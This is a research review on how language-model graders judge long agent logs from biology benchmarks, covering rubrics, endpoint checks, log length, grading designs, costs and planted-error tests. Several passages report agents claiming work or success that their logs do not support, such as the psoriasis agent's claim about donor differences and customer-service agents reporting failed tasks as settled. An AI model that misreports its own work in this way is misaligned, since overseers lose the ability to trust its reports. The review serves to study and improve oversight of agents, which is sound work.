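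Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 graded the spatial logs. All four were also source models, and together they passed only 19 of their 288 runs. Since they could rarely complete the analyses correctly themselves, they must have relied heavily on the rubric to know what a correct analysis looks like. All four had the same rubric, so their agreement isn't surprising.

### A task about the origin of metastases

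Diks and colleagues describe one spatial task in detail. In a mouse model of lung cancer, tumour cells accumulate small edits in their DNA and pass them on when they divide, so cells with similar edits are closely related. The agent receives these edits, along with maps of gene activity in the original tumours and in distant metastases. It has to find the parts of the original tumour most closely related to the metastases and report which gene programs are more or less active there.

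The rubric's chokepoints follow the analysis:

1. Combine the DNA edits with the maps of gene activity.
2. Outline tumour regions of a plausible number and shape.
3. Match metastases to these regions by their DNA edits, since similar gene activity doesn't show that cells are related.
4. Within the original tumour, mark off a connected area that is related to the metastases.
5. Report the gene programs that distinguish this area consistently across several layers of the tumour.

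In the stored answer, five programs are more active, including low oxygen and fibrosis (scarring), and two are less active.

An agent could complete the first four steps correctly, then look at only one layer of the tumour and choose a wrong program. It would fail the endpoint check, but if the five chokepoints carried equal weight, its process score would be 80%, higher than the average passing run's. Neither the graders nor the endpoint check would have made a mistake. Small error rates also add up when the whole answer has to match. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each of seven programs right, it has only a 48% chance of getting all seven right.

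The task also shows how much can depend on the wording of the answer. The stored answer includes fibrosis, but the endpoint check doesn't accept collagen deposition. Diks and colleagues consider collagen deposition plausible in general but not supported for this area. Fibrosis consists largely of excess collagen, so an outside biologist might want to see the evidence for accepting one and rejecting the other.

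According to Workman, no model had solved this task by the time of the talk. When every attempt fails, the endpoint check can't show whether attempts with higher process scores were closer to the right answer.

### Seventy-five logs reviewed by hand

Diks and colleagues reviewed 75 of the spatial logs by hand and assigned each one a main type of behaviour.

| Main behaviour | Logs |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong final answer, or gave a partly correct one | 38 |
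| Overlooked important metadata or a sanity check | 12 |
| Compared the wrong groups | 10 |
| Used an unsuitable spatial method | 6 |
| Relied on prior knowledge or hints in the list of terms | 6 |
| Failed at computation or data handling | 3 |

The 38 is what remains after subtracting the other groups, and it may include some of the passing runs in the sample. Agents in this group had typically done most of the work and had high process scores. This supports the idea that many runs go wrong only at the end.

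The review can't show how common such late failures are, because the reviewers deliberately chose some failures with high process scores. A random sample would probably contain fewer late failures. The group also includes agents that lost credit for using another name for the right thing or a term outside the supplied list. These agents didn't follow the answer format, but their biology may have been correct.

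The 12 logs with overlooked metadata point to a weakness in the rubrics. In tasks comparing adult and aged mice, the authors had deliberately swapped some labels, and the agents consistently missed the swap. An agent that misses it can carry out every later step competently and still get the conclusion backwards. The process score adds up points for separate criteria, so it can credit those later steps even though the mistake made their results meaningless.

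The reviewers also flagged possible problems with the endpoint checks, rubrics and stored answers. Diks and colleagues don't report how many, though that number would help show how much of the mismatch comes from the benchmark.

### Valid answers that the endpoint check rejects

The best evidence that LatchBio's endpoint checks can be wrong comes from SpatialBench, an older benchmark with shorter tasks. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports that six experts attempted all 159 tasks without seeing the stored answers and passed 94. In a second round, new experts passed 21 of the remaining 65, leaving 44 tasks on which no expert's answer matched the stored one.

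In one of these tasks, the agent must select the spots in a tissue sample where a bone-related gene is most active and calculate the correlation between two other genes in those spots. The expert got 0.85, and the stored answer was 0.62. Both led to the conclusion that the two genes are strongly active together, but the number depends on how the analyst normalises the data. The program accepted only a narrow range around 0.62, so it marked the expert's answer wrong.

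Some of the 44 tasks that no expert passed may be sound, because some experts made mistakes or ran out of time. When new experts repeated ten tasks that had passed in the first round, two failed. Models scored 11.6 points higher on average on the 115 tasks that an expert had passed, but dropping the other 44 probably also removed some that were sound but hard.

Other biology benchmarks have similar problems. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) examined 22 questions from BAISBench, a single-cell benchmark, and found that the data didn't support the stored answers to four. Koch and colleagues set BixBench3's pass mark at 0.80, the average score of the files that experts found acceptable, so some of those files must fail unless they all scored exactly 0.80.

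A program that compares text can also reject correct answers when a gene has several names. CD274 is also known as PD-L1 and B7-H1, and the program would accept only one of the three. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) avoids this by looking up genes, organisms and several other kinds of biological terms in reference databases.

The long LatchBio benchmarks have better safeguards than the older one. Diks and colleagues dropped published claims that they couldn't reproduce, and their programs check conclusions instead of exact numbers. The single-cell checks also accept some synonyms. The older benchmark's error rate therefore doesn't apply to the long ones. But LatchBio is still revising its tasks. On December 1, 2026, it released BioBench-Hard, a set of 80 difficult tasks from its benchmarks that it describes as newly improved.

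As a rough calculation, suppose the endpoint check wrongly failed 47 of the spatial runs, as many as it passed, and that these runs had process scores like those of the passing runs. Counting them as successes would raise the AUC only from 0.79 to about 0.81, so wrong rejections on this scale would explain little of the graders' overall weakness. But about 26 of the 47 would be in the top tenth of runs by process score, where the success rate would double from 34% to 68%, so wrong rejections could explain about half of the failures there.

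### Correct answers with low process scores

Passing runs on the spatial benchmark received an average of 72.2% of the available process points. This is surprisingly low if the chokepoints are decisions that any sound analysis has to get right. Some agents may have used a valid method that the rubric didn't cover, and others may have reached the right answer through prior knowledge or luck. The graders may also have missed evidence in some logs.

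Zhang and Li show that agents can answer many easier questions from prior knowledge. On 18 BAISBench questions, agents based on Claude models were correct 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. In one run, the correct answer was a gene that Zhang and Li had deleted from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as the only option left, and got full marks.

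These were short questions with a limited set of answers, and agents nearly always succeeded on them. The LatchBio tasks are much harder to answer from memory. Diks and colleagues removed information that could identify the original study, and many of the spatial tasks test unpublished results or are structured so that memorised literature is unlikely to be enough. Still, a pass doesn't prove that the agent analysed the data correctly, so a grader may be right to give a passing run a low process score.

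Zhang and Li also point out that no grader can tell from a single log whether an agent would follow the evidence if the data changed. Two agents could produce identical logs and answers from the original data, but with changed data, one would follow the new evidence while the other would repeat its old answer.

The rubric may also reward things that don't determine the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes on the spatial benchmark but had an average process score of only 46.5%, and Diks and colleagues suspect weaknesses in either the rubrics or the stored answers. They also found that pass rates didn't rise steadily with process scores across the middle of the range. This is weak evidence against the rubrics, because outside the top tenth there were only about two passes per tenth, and such small numbers would vary by chance alone.

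### Expert audits

Biologists would need to reread the logs to find out why process scores and results differ. Diks and colleagues call for such audits, to distinguish valid alternative analyses from overgenerous process scores and ordinary mistakes by the agent. A good place to start would be the roughly 50 spatial runs that failed despite process scores in the top tenth, and the runs that passed with low process scores. A random sample of the other logs would show how common each problem is overall.

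The auditors should come from outside LatchBio, and at least two should read each log independently, without knowing its endpoint result or process score. They would also need the data, because a log alone may not show whether a conclusion is right.

They would first decide whether the data support the agent's answer. If they accept an answer that the program rejected, the endpoint check is too narrow. They would then score each rubric criterion. Comparing their scores with the model graders' scores would reveal the graders' mistakes.

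The auditors' own process scores would also test the rubric. If those scores agreed with the corrected results much more closely than the model graders' scores did, the graders would be the main problem. If not, better graders wouldn't help much, as on the microscopy runs of Pan and colleagues. If the auditors gave a run a high process score but judged its answer wrong, that run would be a true late failure.

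An audit would take a lot of expert time. According to Workman, three people took about a week to build each long spatial task, and an auditor would have to understand the task nearly as well as they did to recognise a valid alternative.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark of 129 genetics and biomedical problems that use simulated data, so the developers know the right answers. They checked that reasonable differences in method still lead to an accepted result and that plausible but wrong analyses fail. If model graders scored logs from this benchmark, a high process score on a failed run would be much less likely to reflect a faulty endpoint check. There would also be more successes to compare with failures, because the strongest model at the time of testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 28.7% of the problems.

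## Experiments on the length of the log

An expert audit would show how often graders miss evidence, but not whether they miss it because the log is long. Length can cause mistakes in several ways. The log may not fit into the grader's context window, so the software rejects it or cuts part of it. If the log fits, the grader may still overlook the decisive line, such as the one at step 62 of the psoriasis run. The grader may also find all the relevant lines but fail to combine them. For example, to check whether natural killer cells differ most, it has to connect the marker genes at step 35 with the claim at step 81. Or it may rely on the agent's closing summary, which is much easier to compare with a rubric than 80 steps of code and tables.

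Graders may miss false claims even in short logs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested graders on logs that ended with a false claim. In one six-step log, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in any tool output. A fairly small grader went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly.

### Long logs usually come from hard tasks

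Agents take more steps when a task is difficult or when they get stuck, so graders could do worse on long logs even if length itself did no harm. Most of the available evidence doesn't separate the effect of length from these other causes.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) measured how well graders judge the individual steps of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of the logs, the graders' accuracy on single steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy at finding the first error by 11 to 22 points. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, identified the correct step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130. Part of this drop occurs because a longer log has more steps to choose from. For logs in the middle of each range, the method was about 10 times as accurate as random guessing on the shorter logs and 14 times as accurate on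 the longer ones.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), graders chose the better of two logs for the same task. Their accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than chance. But few pairs can have exceeded 32,000 tokens, since pairs averaged only about 13,000 even in the group of tasks with the longest logs. The pairs that did exceed 32,000 came from groups that include the harder planning and error-recovery tasks.

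One comparison that includes biology logs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), tested six graders, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They found the exact failing step in up to 63.2% of short logs from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and in at most 26.8% of long logs from software engineering. The two sets of logs differ in both subject and length, so either could explain the gap. Subject clearly matters for the easier task of detecting whether a log contains any failure. On that task, graders had an F1 score, which counts both missed failures and false alarms, of about 88% on logs of command-line tasks and 70% on the software logs, though the command-line logs were just as long.

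*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the effects of context length and number of steps separately, but in agents doing tasks, not in graders. Success fell as tasks required more steps. Padding the context with extra text lowered success overall but did not make this decline steeper. If graders behave similarly, a log with a long chain of dependent decisions would be harder to grade than an equally long log full of routine output.

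### Tests that vary the length of the input

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a grader reads a long text and picks the better of two answers to a question about it. They tested four open models on seven ranges of length, up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well on texts shorter than 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The models often ignored the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted their choice. This may be why some results were worse than chance, including 0% for Llama 3.3 70B on one task at 128,000 tokens.

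Newer models do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 243 pairs from the same benchmark, with 4,000 to 64,000 tokens each. GPT-5.6 scored about 81% at every length. Kev-4B, a small model specialised in such decisions, scored 78.0% at 4,000 tokens, about 20 points less at 8,000 and 44.4% at 64,000. At 4,000 tokens, the difference between Kev-4B and the large models was not statistically significant, so a test on short inputs alone would have suggested that it could replace them more cheaply.

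The result for GPT-5.6 is encouraging but not conclusive. Only 17 pairs had 64,000 tokens, so the margin of error is about 19 points. The pairs also differed between lengths, and none were agent logs.

Two other models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* could take only 32,000 tokens. Their overall accuracy was about 46%, but they reached 70% and 74% on the pairs that fitted within that limit. Counting rejected inputs as wrong answers can understate how well a model with a small context window judges the inputs it can read.

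*The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment on agent logs. It increased the length of the logs from 2 to 64 turns while keeping the key information the same. Two of the seven models went from near-perfect to barely better than chance, and nothing in their results on short logs predicted this. Evaluators therefore need to test the specific grader they use, at the log lengths they use it for.

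The effect of length also depends on the type of question. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) kept the evidence fixed and added irrelevant text. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on questions that a single passage could answer but fell substantially on questions that required several facts. In the psoriasis run, extra length should therefore have little effect on grading the criterion about multiple testing, which step 81 alone settles, and is more likely to harm grading of the criterion about donors.

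### Where the evidence sits

*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers moved the document containing an answer to different places among other documents. Language models were best at using information near the beginning or end of a long input and worst at using information in the middle. Models soon improved on simple versions of this test. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), Claude 2.1 found 27% of planted sentences, while its successor Claude 3 Opus found more than 99%. However, a random sentence stands out in an unrelated text, whereas step 62 of the psoriasis run is a line of ordinary code among many others.

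Later tests disagree on where in a text models are weakest. *NeedleChain* (2025), which requires models to combine a series of facts, found that a fact's position in the text made little difference, but that models lost track of facts in the middle of the chain of reasoning. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), models were worst at finding security flaws near the end of a code file. *LongGuard* (2026) found that only some small safety classifiers had the earlier weakness in the middle of the input, and that it grew as the input got longer.

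The beginning of an agent log may matter most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents, using AI tools for annotation, and found that most faults were introduced early. In most runs, the log already contained evidence that could have been used to prevent the failure. A grader has to detect an early mistake and still account for it after a long stretch of work that may look competent.

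### Segments with a running record

*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) tested agents on food delivery, restaurant and travel tasks. The grader reads each log in overlapping segments, carrying forward relevant information and a list of criteria. Once a segment satisfies a criterion, the software permanently marks that criterion as met.

The team compared this method with giving the grader the full log at once. Both methods used the same grader (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), rubric and human-labelled logs.

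| | Segments | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on whole tasks | 95% | 90% |
| Correct verdicts on single criteria | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.60 |

This comparison is useful evidence because only the way the grader read the logs changed. But the difference is smaller than it looks from the kappas. If the team used one log for each of its 100 multi-service tasks, reading in segments corrected the verdict on a net five logs. The team attributes the difference to the grader's limited ability with long inputs, so a model from late 2026 might gain less from segments. The rubric mattered far more than the segments, since kappa fell to 0.02 without it.

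Permanent marks are a problem for criteria that later steps can undo. Suppose the psoriasis agent had compared the groups by donor at step 50, then replaced that analysis with the faulty test at step 62. The grader would have marked the criterion as met at step 50 and could not have removed the mark. Permanent marks also let false passes accumulate. If a grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly marking a criterion as met in each segment, the chance of a false pass over 11 segments is about 20%.

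### One full reading per criterion

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a grader reread a web agent's complete log for each criterion. Human annotators labelled 120 logs from Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 81 steps per task. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with the annotators with a kappa of 0.79 on single criteria and 0.85 on whether a log met all of them. A grader that gave one overall verdict per log reached only 0.51. It rejected 30% of the logs the annotators had accepted, compared with 3% when each criterion was graded separately.

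This doesn't show that the repeated reading helped, because the overall verdict came from an older method without the rubric. VitaBench suggests that a rubric alone can make a large difference. A fair comparison would give both graders the same rubric. Dev and colleagues made roughly this comparison on their DNA-ordering logs, and GPT-4.1's error was more than twice as high when it scored the requirements in separate calls.

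*MyPCBench* uses the same method and grader as Odysseys. It has 1,191 criteria over 184 tasks, so testing one source model takes 1,191 readings of complete logs. It relies on the comparison with annotators in Odysseys as evidence that the grader is accurate, but its tasks are different. MyPCBench agents work through a simulated person's emails, bank records and calendar, and often use shell commands.

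### Labels for every step

A grader can also label each step of a log. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides computer tasks into subgoals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. For each step, the grader identifies the subgoal the agent is pursuing and judges whether that subgoal is feasible and whether the step advances or completes it.

The first design used a separate call for every combination of step and subgoal. An average log has 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so this takes about 500 calls for the first question alone. The second design used one call per step, with the earlier labels included. The final design put the whole log into a single call because the separate calls kept reusing the same information. The paper doesn't report how accurate the earlier designs were.

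The table compares the best grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the logs independently. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
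| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The average input was 144,566 tokens, so a strong grader can follow a long log and recognise completed work almost as well as a person. It is much weaker at judging feasibility and progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because these questions are more subjective, but people still agreed on them with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87, so subjectivity can't explain the whole gap. Many criteria for biology logs resemble the question about progress, because they concern whether a step was sensible.

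Grading all 305 logs cost about $250, or 82 cents per log, whereas human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per log. Only the GPT-5.6 models could handle requests this large, which could include hundreds of screenshots. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors.

The method may not transfer easily to biology. The benchmark includes only tasks whose subgoals have a fixed order, and the grader's instructions rule out returning to an earlier subgoal. A biology agent might reasonably go back and cluster its cells again after seeing a strange result.

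### Summaries and shortened logs

*DigiData* (2025), which covers agents that operate phones, uses one model call per step to describe that step. The grader then reads the descriptions together with the first and last screens. This saves a lot of space, but the model writes each description without information about which details will matter. For step 62 of the psoriasis run, it might write "runs a statistical test for differences between the groups", which is correct but leaves out the mistake.

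Cutting the middle of the log takes less compute. *UniClawBench* (2026) shows its grader the beginning and end of a large log, and lets it open one specific part if evidence seems to be missing. Pan and colleagues kept only the beginning and end of their microscopy transcripts. This method keeps the agent's closing summary but may remove evidence that contradicts it.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that graders were less accurate on inputs that the software had to cut to fit their context window. Those inputs may also have been harder, so cutting them may not explain the whole difference.

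A summary does less harm if the reader can go back to the original. *Transect* (2026) condenses long logs into reports with excerpts and optional links to the full text, and a human reviewer judges the agent's performance.

### Graders that search the log or rerun code

Some logs are too long for any of this to be practical. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) deals with research agents whose logs can exceed 4 million characters, or roughly a million tokens. Its grader can use a command line to search the log and to repeat calculations that need little compute when a claim looks suspicious. The grader must fill in a section for each stage of the research, so that it can't ignore a whole stage, and it must support its findings with line numbers, file names or exact values. A program rejects reports that are too vague.

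Rerunning code can reveal mistakes that reading would miss, such as a wrong unit. But to search a log, the grader has to know what to look for. In the psoriasis log, a search for "donor" would find the error message at step 61, right above the faulty line. If the agent had run the wrong test from the start, there would be no error message, and the same search might find only the input table and the reassuring final claim.

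Line numbers make a finding easy to check, but they don't show which parts of the log the grader never opened. There is also little evidence so far that graders that gather evidence or check their own work are more accurate overall. You et al. compared five such graders with plain graders on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly measure preferences between answers, so a grader may not score higher on them for finding evidence in a long log.

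### What the designs cost

Suppose a log has 200,000 tokens and the rubric has 25 criteria of 100 tokens each. The table shows how many tokens the grader would process.

| Design | Calculation | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One call for everything | 200,000 + 2,500 | 202,500 |
| One call per criterion | 25 × 200,100 | 5,002,500 |
| 11 segments of 20,000 tokens, overlapping by 2,000, each with the rubric and a record of 1,500 tokens | 11 × 24,000 | 264,000 |
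| A summary of 20,000 tokens, then one call for all criteria | 200,000 + 22,500 | 222,500 |
| A search that opens 20 excerpts of 3,000 tokens, one at a time | 21 × 2,500 + 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) | 682,500 |

The grader reads only 60,000 tokens of the log, but the search uses many more in total because the software sends all the earlier excerpts back to the model at every turn.

The costs that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report imply a price of about $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, grading a log on all criteria in one call would cost 81 cents, and using a separate call for each criterion would cost $20. Grading a thousand logs would cost $810 with the first method and $20,000 with the second. Providers usually charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier request, so putting the log before the criterion would reduce the cost of separate calls.

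An evaluator could also use a cheaper model, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about 20 cents per million input tokens. At that price, 25 readings with Luna would cost $1, slightly more than one reading with Sol. On OSWorld-Pro, Luna judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly at its highest effort setting, compared with 94.1% for Sol. Nobody seems to have tested whether 25 readings by Luna are more accurate than one by Sol.

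### The missing experiment on biology logs

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of length on the grading of biology logs. The logs in the BixBench comparison differ in subject as well as length. The low error on TwistDNA shows that graders can handle logs of up to tens of thousands of tokens when the task is fairly easy to grade, but BixBench3 logs are probably much longer.

A suitable experiment could start with pairs of short biology logs, where one log contains a single known mistake, such as the test on individual cells, and the other is a correct version. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers software that edits the agent's messages in a log so that they violate or satisfy a rubric. In biology, a different test would also produce a different list of genes, so the researchers would have to rerun the analysis from the changed step onwards as well as edit the messages.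 Two biologists should then confirm that each pair differs only in the intended way.

The researchers would then lengthen every log to, say, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens without changing the evidence or the closing claim. Tang and colleagues create training data in a similar way. They pick out the important passages of a text, have a strong model judge only those, and then add the rest back. In a biology log, the added material should be real work from the same project, such as the analysis of other cell types, because random text would be too easy to ignore.

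Different versions of the log should place the mistake near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. For criteria that depend on two pieces of evidence, the distance between them should also vary. Removing the closing claim from another set of versions would show how much the grader relies on it.

Comparing each log with a longer version of itself keeps the experiment fairly small. Suppose a grader catches the mistake only in the shorter version for 20% of flawed logs, and only in the longer version for 5%. About 85 flawed logs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment also needs the correct versions of the logs, because without them a grader that only becomes stricter as logs grow would seem to get better at finding mistakes.

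## Experiments on fluent but wrong work

The psoriasis run ends with a well-written claim that the agent accounted for differences between donors, but the agent's code did not. A grader that accepts this claim gives a false pass. A grader is lenient if its false-pass rate is higher than its false-fail rate. By this definition, Pan and colleagues' grader for microscopy runs was lenient, while Ma and colleagues' grader for everyday assistants was strict.

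A rubric may be designed to give partial credit for sound steps in a run that reaches a wrong answer, which is one reason failed runs can have high process scores. The grader is lenient only if it also gives points for steps that the agent got wrong. Researchers can't detect this leniency from a total score, so they have to compare individual verdicts with known answers.

### How often graders accept wrong work

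Some of the highest false-pass rates come from grading short feedback on computer programs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then grade all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback (false fails) but accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback (false passes).

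Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that rejected 4% of the valid feedback and accepted 75% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts on 91% of items, slightly less than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

In medicine, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared graders with clinicians on whether a chatbot's answers were complete. The graders accepted 8,759 answers that clinicians considered incomplete and rejected 3,440 that clinicians considered complete. These counts are pooled over several graders and data sets and are not rates. If the clinicians found most answers incomplete, the graders had more opportunities for false passes than for false rejections.

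### Planting errors in good logs

Researchers can plant errors in logs themselves instead of collecting expert verdicts on many flawed logs. They start with a log they have checked, change one thing, such as a tool result, an argument like a gene name, or a conclusion, and have the grader judge both versions separately. If the score doesn't fall for the altered version, the grader has missed the error.

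The verdict on the original log matters as much as the verdict on the altered one. *trajectory-judge* planted 300 errors in customer-support logs and also included 100 correct logs. One small model flagged 397 of the 400, so it caught 99% of the errors without being able to tell good logs from bad. A better measure is paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of altered logs flagged − share of their originals flagged

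A larger model given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the altered logs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Its paired discrimination was 0.16. When the same model received the full log and an instruction to check every step, it caught 86% of the errors and flagged none of the correct logs, and its paired discrimination rose to 0.83.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this method on agents that look up patient records and order tests and drugs, a task closer to biology. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct logs, putting one error in each copy. Six open-weight models (which anyone can download) graded them.

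| Planted error | Average share caught with the full log |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 98% |
| Laboratory test skipped before an order | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% |
| Order reported but never placed | 80% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 49% |

Overall, the graders missed 16% of the errors and flagged 6% of the correct logs. Two models from the same family erred in opposite directions, although they had the same instructions. GPT-OSS 20B was lenient, with a false-pass rate of 29% and a false-fail rate of 1%. The larger GPT-OSS 120B was strict, with a false-pass rate of 4% and a false-fail rate of 14%.

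A false-pass rate of 16% would be a serious problem on hard biology tasks because correct runs are rare. If a grader with Ghafouri's average error rates judged the runs on LatchBio's spatial benchmark, where only 5.9% of runs pass, nearly three quarters of the runs it accepted would be wrong.

The clinical tasks are also short, with at most eight rounds, and many of the planted errors contradict a value elsewhere in the log. Graders do much worse on agents that search for information and write long research reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each log or report and had 14 models score the original and flawed versions separately. A grader succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best graders did so for 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in reports.

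These figures aren't directly comparable with Ghafouri's, because a tie counted as a failure. Some of the failures could be cases where the grader detected a bad step in a long log but treated it as minor and gave both versions the same score.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In *trajectory-judge*, the step-checking grader caught 44 of 50 planted errors in which the agent stopped too early. When a language model ran the agent, all 13 natural failures were early stops, and the grader caught only 6. In each of the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and written a reply that read as if the matter were settled. Thirteen failures are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the difference is large.

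### Missing work

An omission, unlike an added error, leaves no line in the log for a grader to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether this matters using 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. Eight versions of a grader scored the notes. Counting ties as half, the correct note received the better score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

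Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which runs such graders, so the poor results do not obviously serve the company's commercial interest. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that graders caught most of the false findings planted in radiology reports but undercounted missing findings when a report omitted more than one.

This is a problem for biology logs because many serious mistakes are omitted checks. If an agent doesn't compare the sample labels with the data, every line in its log may still look reasonable.

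### Why graders accept wrong work

Confident closing claims are one likely cause. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, had five models grade customer-service logs. Some agents had failed and admitted it, while others had failed but claimed success. The graders should have treated both groups as failures. But when Advani paired one log from each group, in 70% to 82% of pairs the graders rated the agent that admitted failure as more likely to have failed. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because an agent that gives up often leaves clearer evidence of failure.

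But wording can't be the whole explanation. Advani also tested graders on logs from agents that operate personal apps. These logs listed only actions, with no closing message, and the graders did no better. Advani's analysis suggests that they took a long series of actions as a sign of success. Ghafouri's results suggest that an agent's stated reasoning can sway a grader even when the agent's actions stay the same.

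Graders may also lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, as with the mislabelled T cells in the psoriasis run. Training on medical text didn't solve this in Ghafouri's experiment. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, did worse than the general model and was the only grader to miss tenfold overdoses, accepting four of nine. Ghafouri also read 40 of the graders' explanations for accepting a log. In nine, the explanation mentioned that a reported value contradicted the record, but the grader accepted the log anyway. Fixing those nine errors would require a clearer rule about what counts as a failure, rather than more knowledge.

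Jain and colleagues call the pattern in their results "agreeableness", but this term names the error rates without explaining them. Results in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) suggest that models don't simply tend to say yes. If they did, changing the wording of a question should have a fairly consistent effect. Changing a neutral prompt to a yes-or-no question cut the share of wrong "yes" answers from 89% to 19% on a question about liability limits in contracts, but only from 92% to 87% on a task about recognising definitions. These were classification tasks, so the effect on grading could differ.

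A rubric can also make it too easy for a grader to mistake a related phrase for the required work. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a grader judged whether a text gave a patient a particular diagnosis. Of its 51 positive verdicts, 19 were wrong, and in 15 of those the only evidence it cited was a description of symptoms. A grader could make the same mistake with a biology criterion such as "addresses differences between donors", because the sentence at step 81 of the psoriasis run mentions those differences.

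### When graders are too strict

Graders can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, which works out to 15% of the correct answers and 3% of the incorrect ones. Some of the correct answers it failed were not very specific.

Strict graders often penalise gaps that an expert would consider unimportant. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, this was the most common reason for false fails, accounting for 50% to 81% of them depending on the grading method. However, another language model assigned the reasons. In biology, a grader might fail an agent for leaving out a plot that doesn't affect the conclusion.

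The same grader can be too strict with good work and too lenient with bad work. Most graders in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* reported too many significant errors in radiology reports where experts had found fewer than six, and too few where experts had found more than six. A biology grader with this pattern would make strong and weak agents look more alike than they are.

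Telling a grader to be stricter may make it miss fewer errors but flag more correct work. Fox and colleagues tested two prompts on 300 medical texts that physicians had labelled. The prompts were nearly identical, but one also asked whether the text was complete. With that question, the grader caught 97% of the flawed texts instead of 88%, but it also flagged 73% of the correct ones instead of 53%. Its AUC stayed at about 0.8, so it flagged more texts without getting better at distinguishing flawed texts from correct ones.

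### A biology example with swapped sample labels

Suppose the psoriasis agent identifies every cell type correctly and compares the groups by donor, but the laboratory has swapped two samples. The sample table lists donor 3 as a woman with psoriasis and donor 6 as a healthy man, but the cells under each label come from the other person.

A table of gene activity at step 20 of the log contains a clue. The cells labelled "donor 3" have high activity of RPS4Y1, a gene on the Y chromosome, and those labelled "donor 6" have high activity of XIST, which is normally active only in female cells. The agent prints the table and continues to the next step.

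Each group of four now contains one person from the other group. If a gene's average activity is P in people with psoriasis and H in healthy people, the expected difference is:

(3P + H)/4 − (3H + P)/4 = (P − H)/2

The swap halves the apparent difference, so the agent will probably miss some of the affected genes and may name the wrong cell type. The final report can still look excellent because the markers are right and the statistical method is appropriate.

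| | Vague criterion | Precise criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Did the agent check the data and identify cell types using suitable markers? | Did the agent notice, by any valid method, that the samples of donors 3 and 6 are swapped, and correct or exclude them before comparing the groups? Quote the line that shows this. If there is no such line, answer no. |
| Evidence in the log | Code that removes damaged cells, and the right markers for each cluster | The table at step 20, but no correction or exclusion |
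| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

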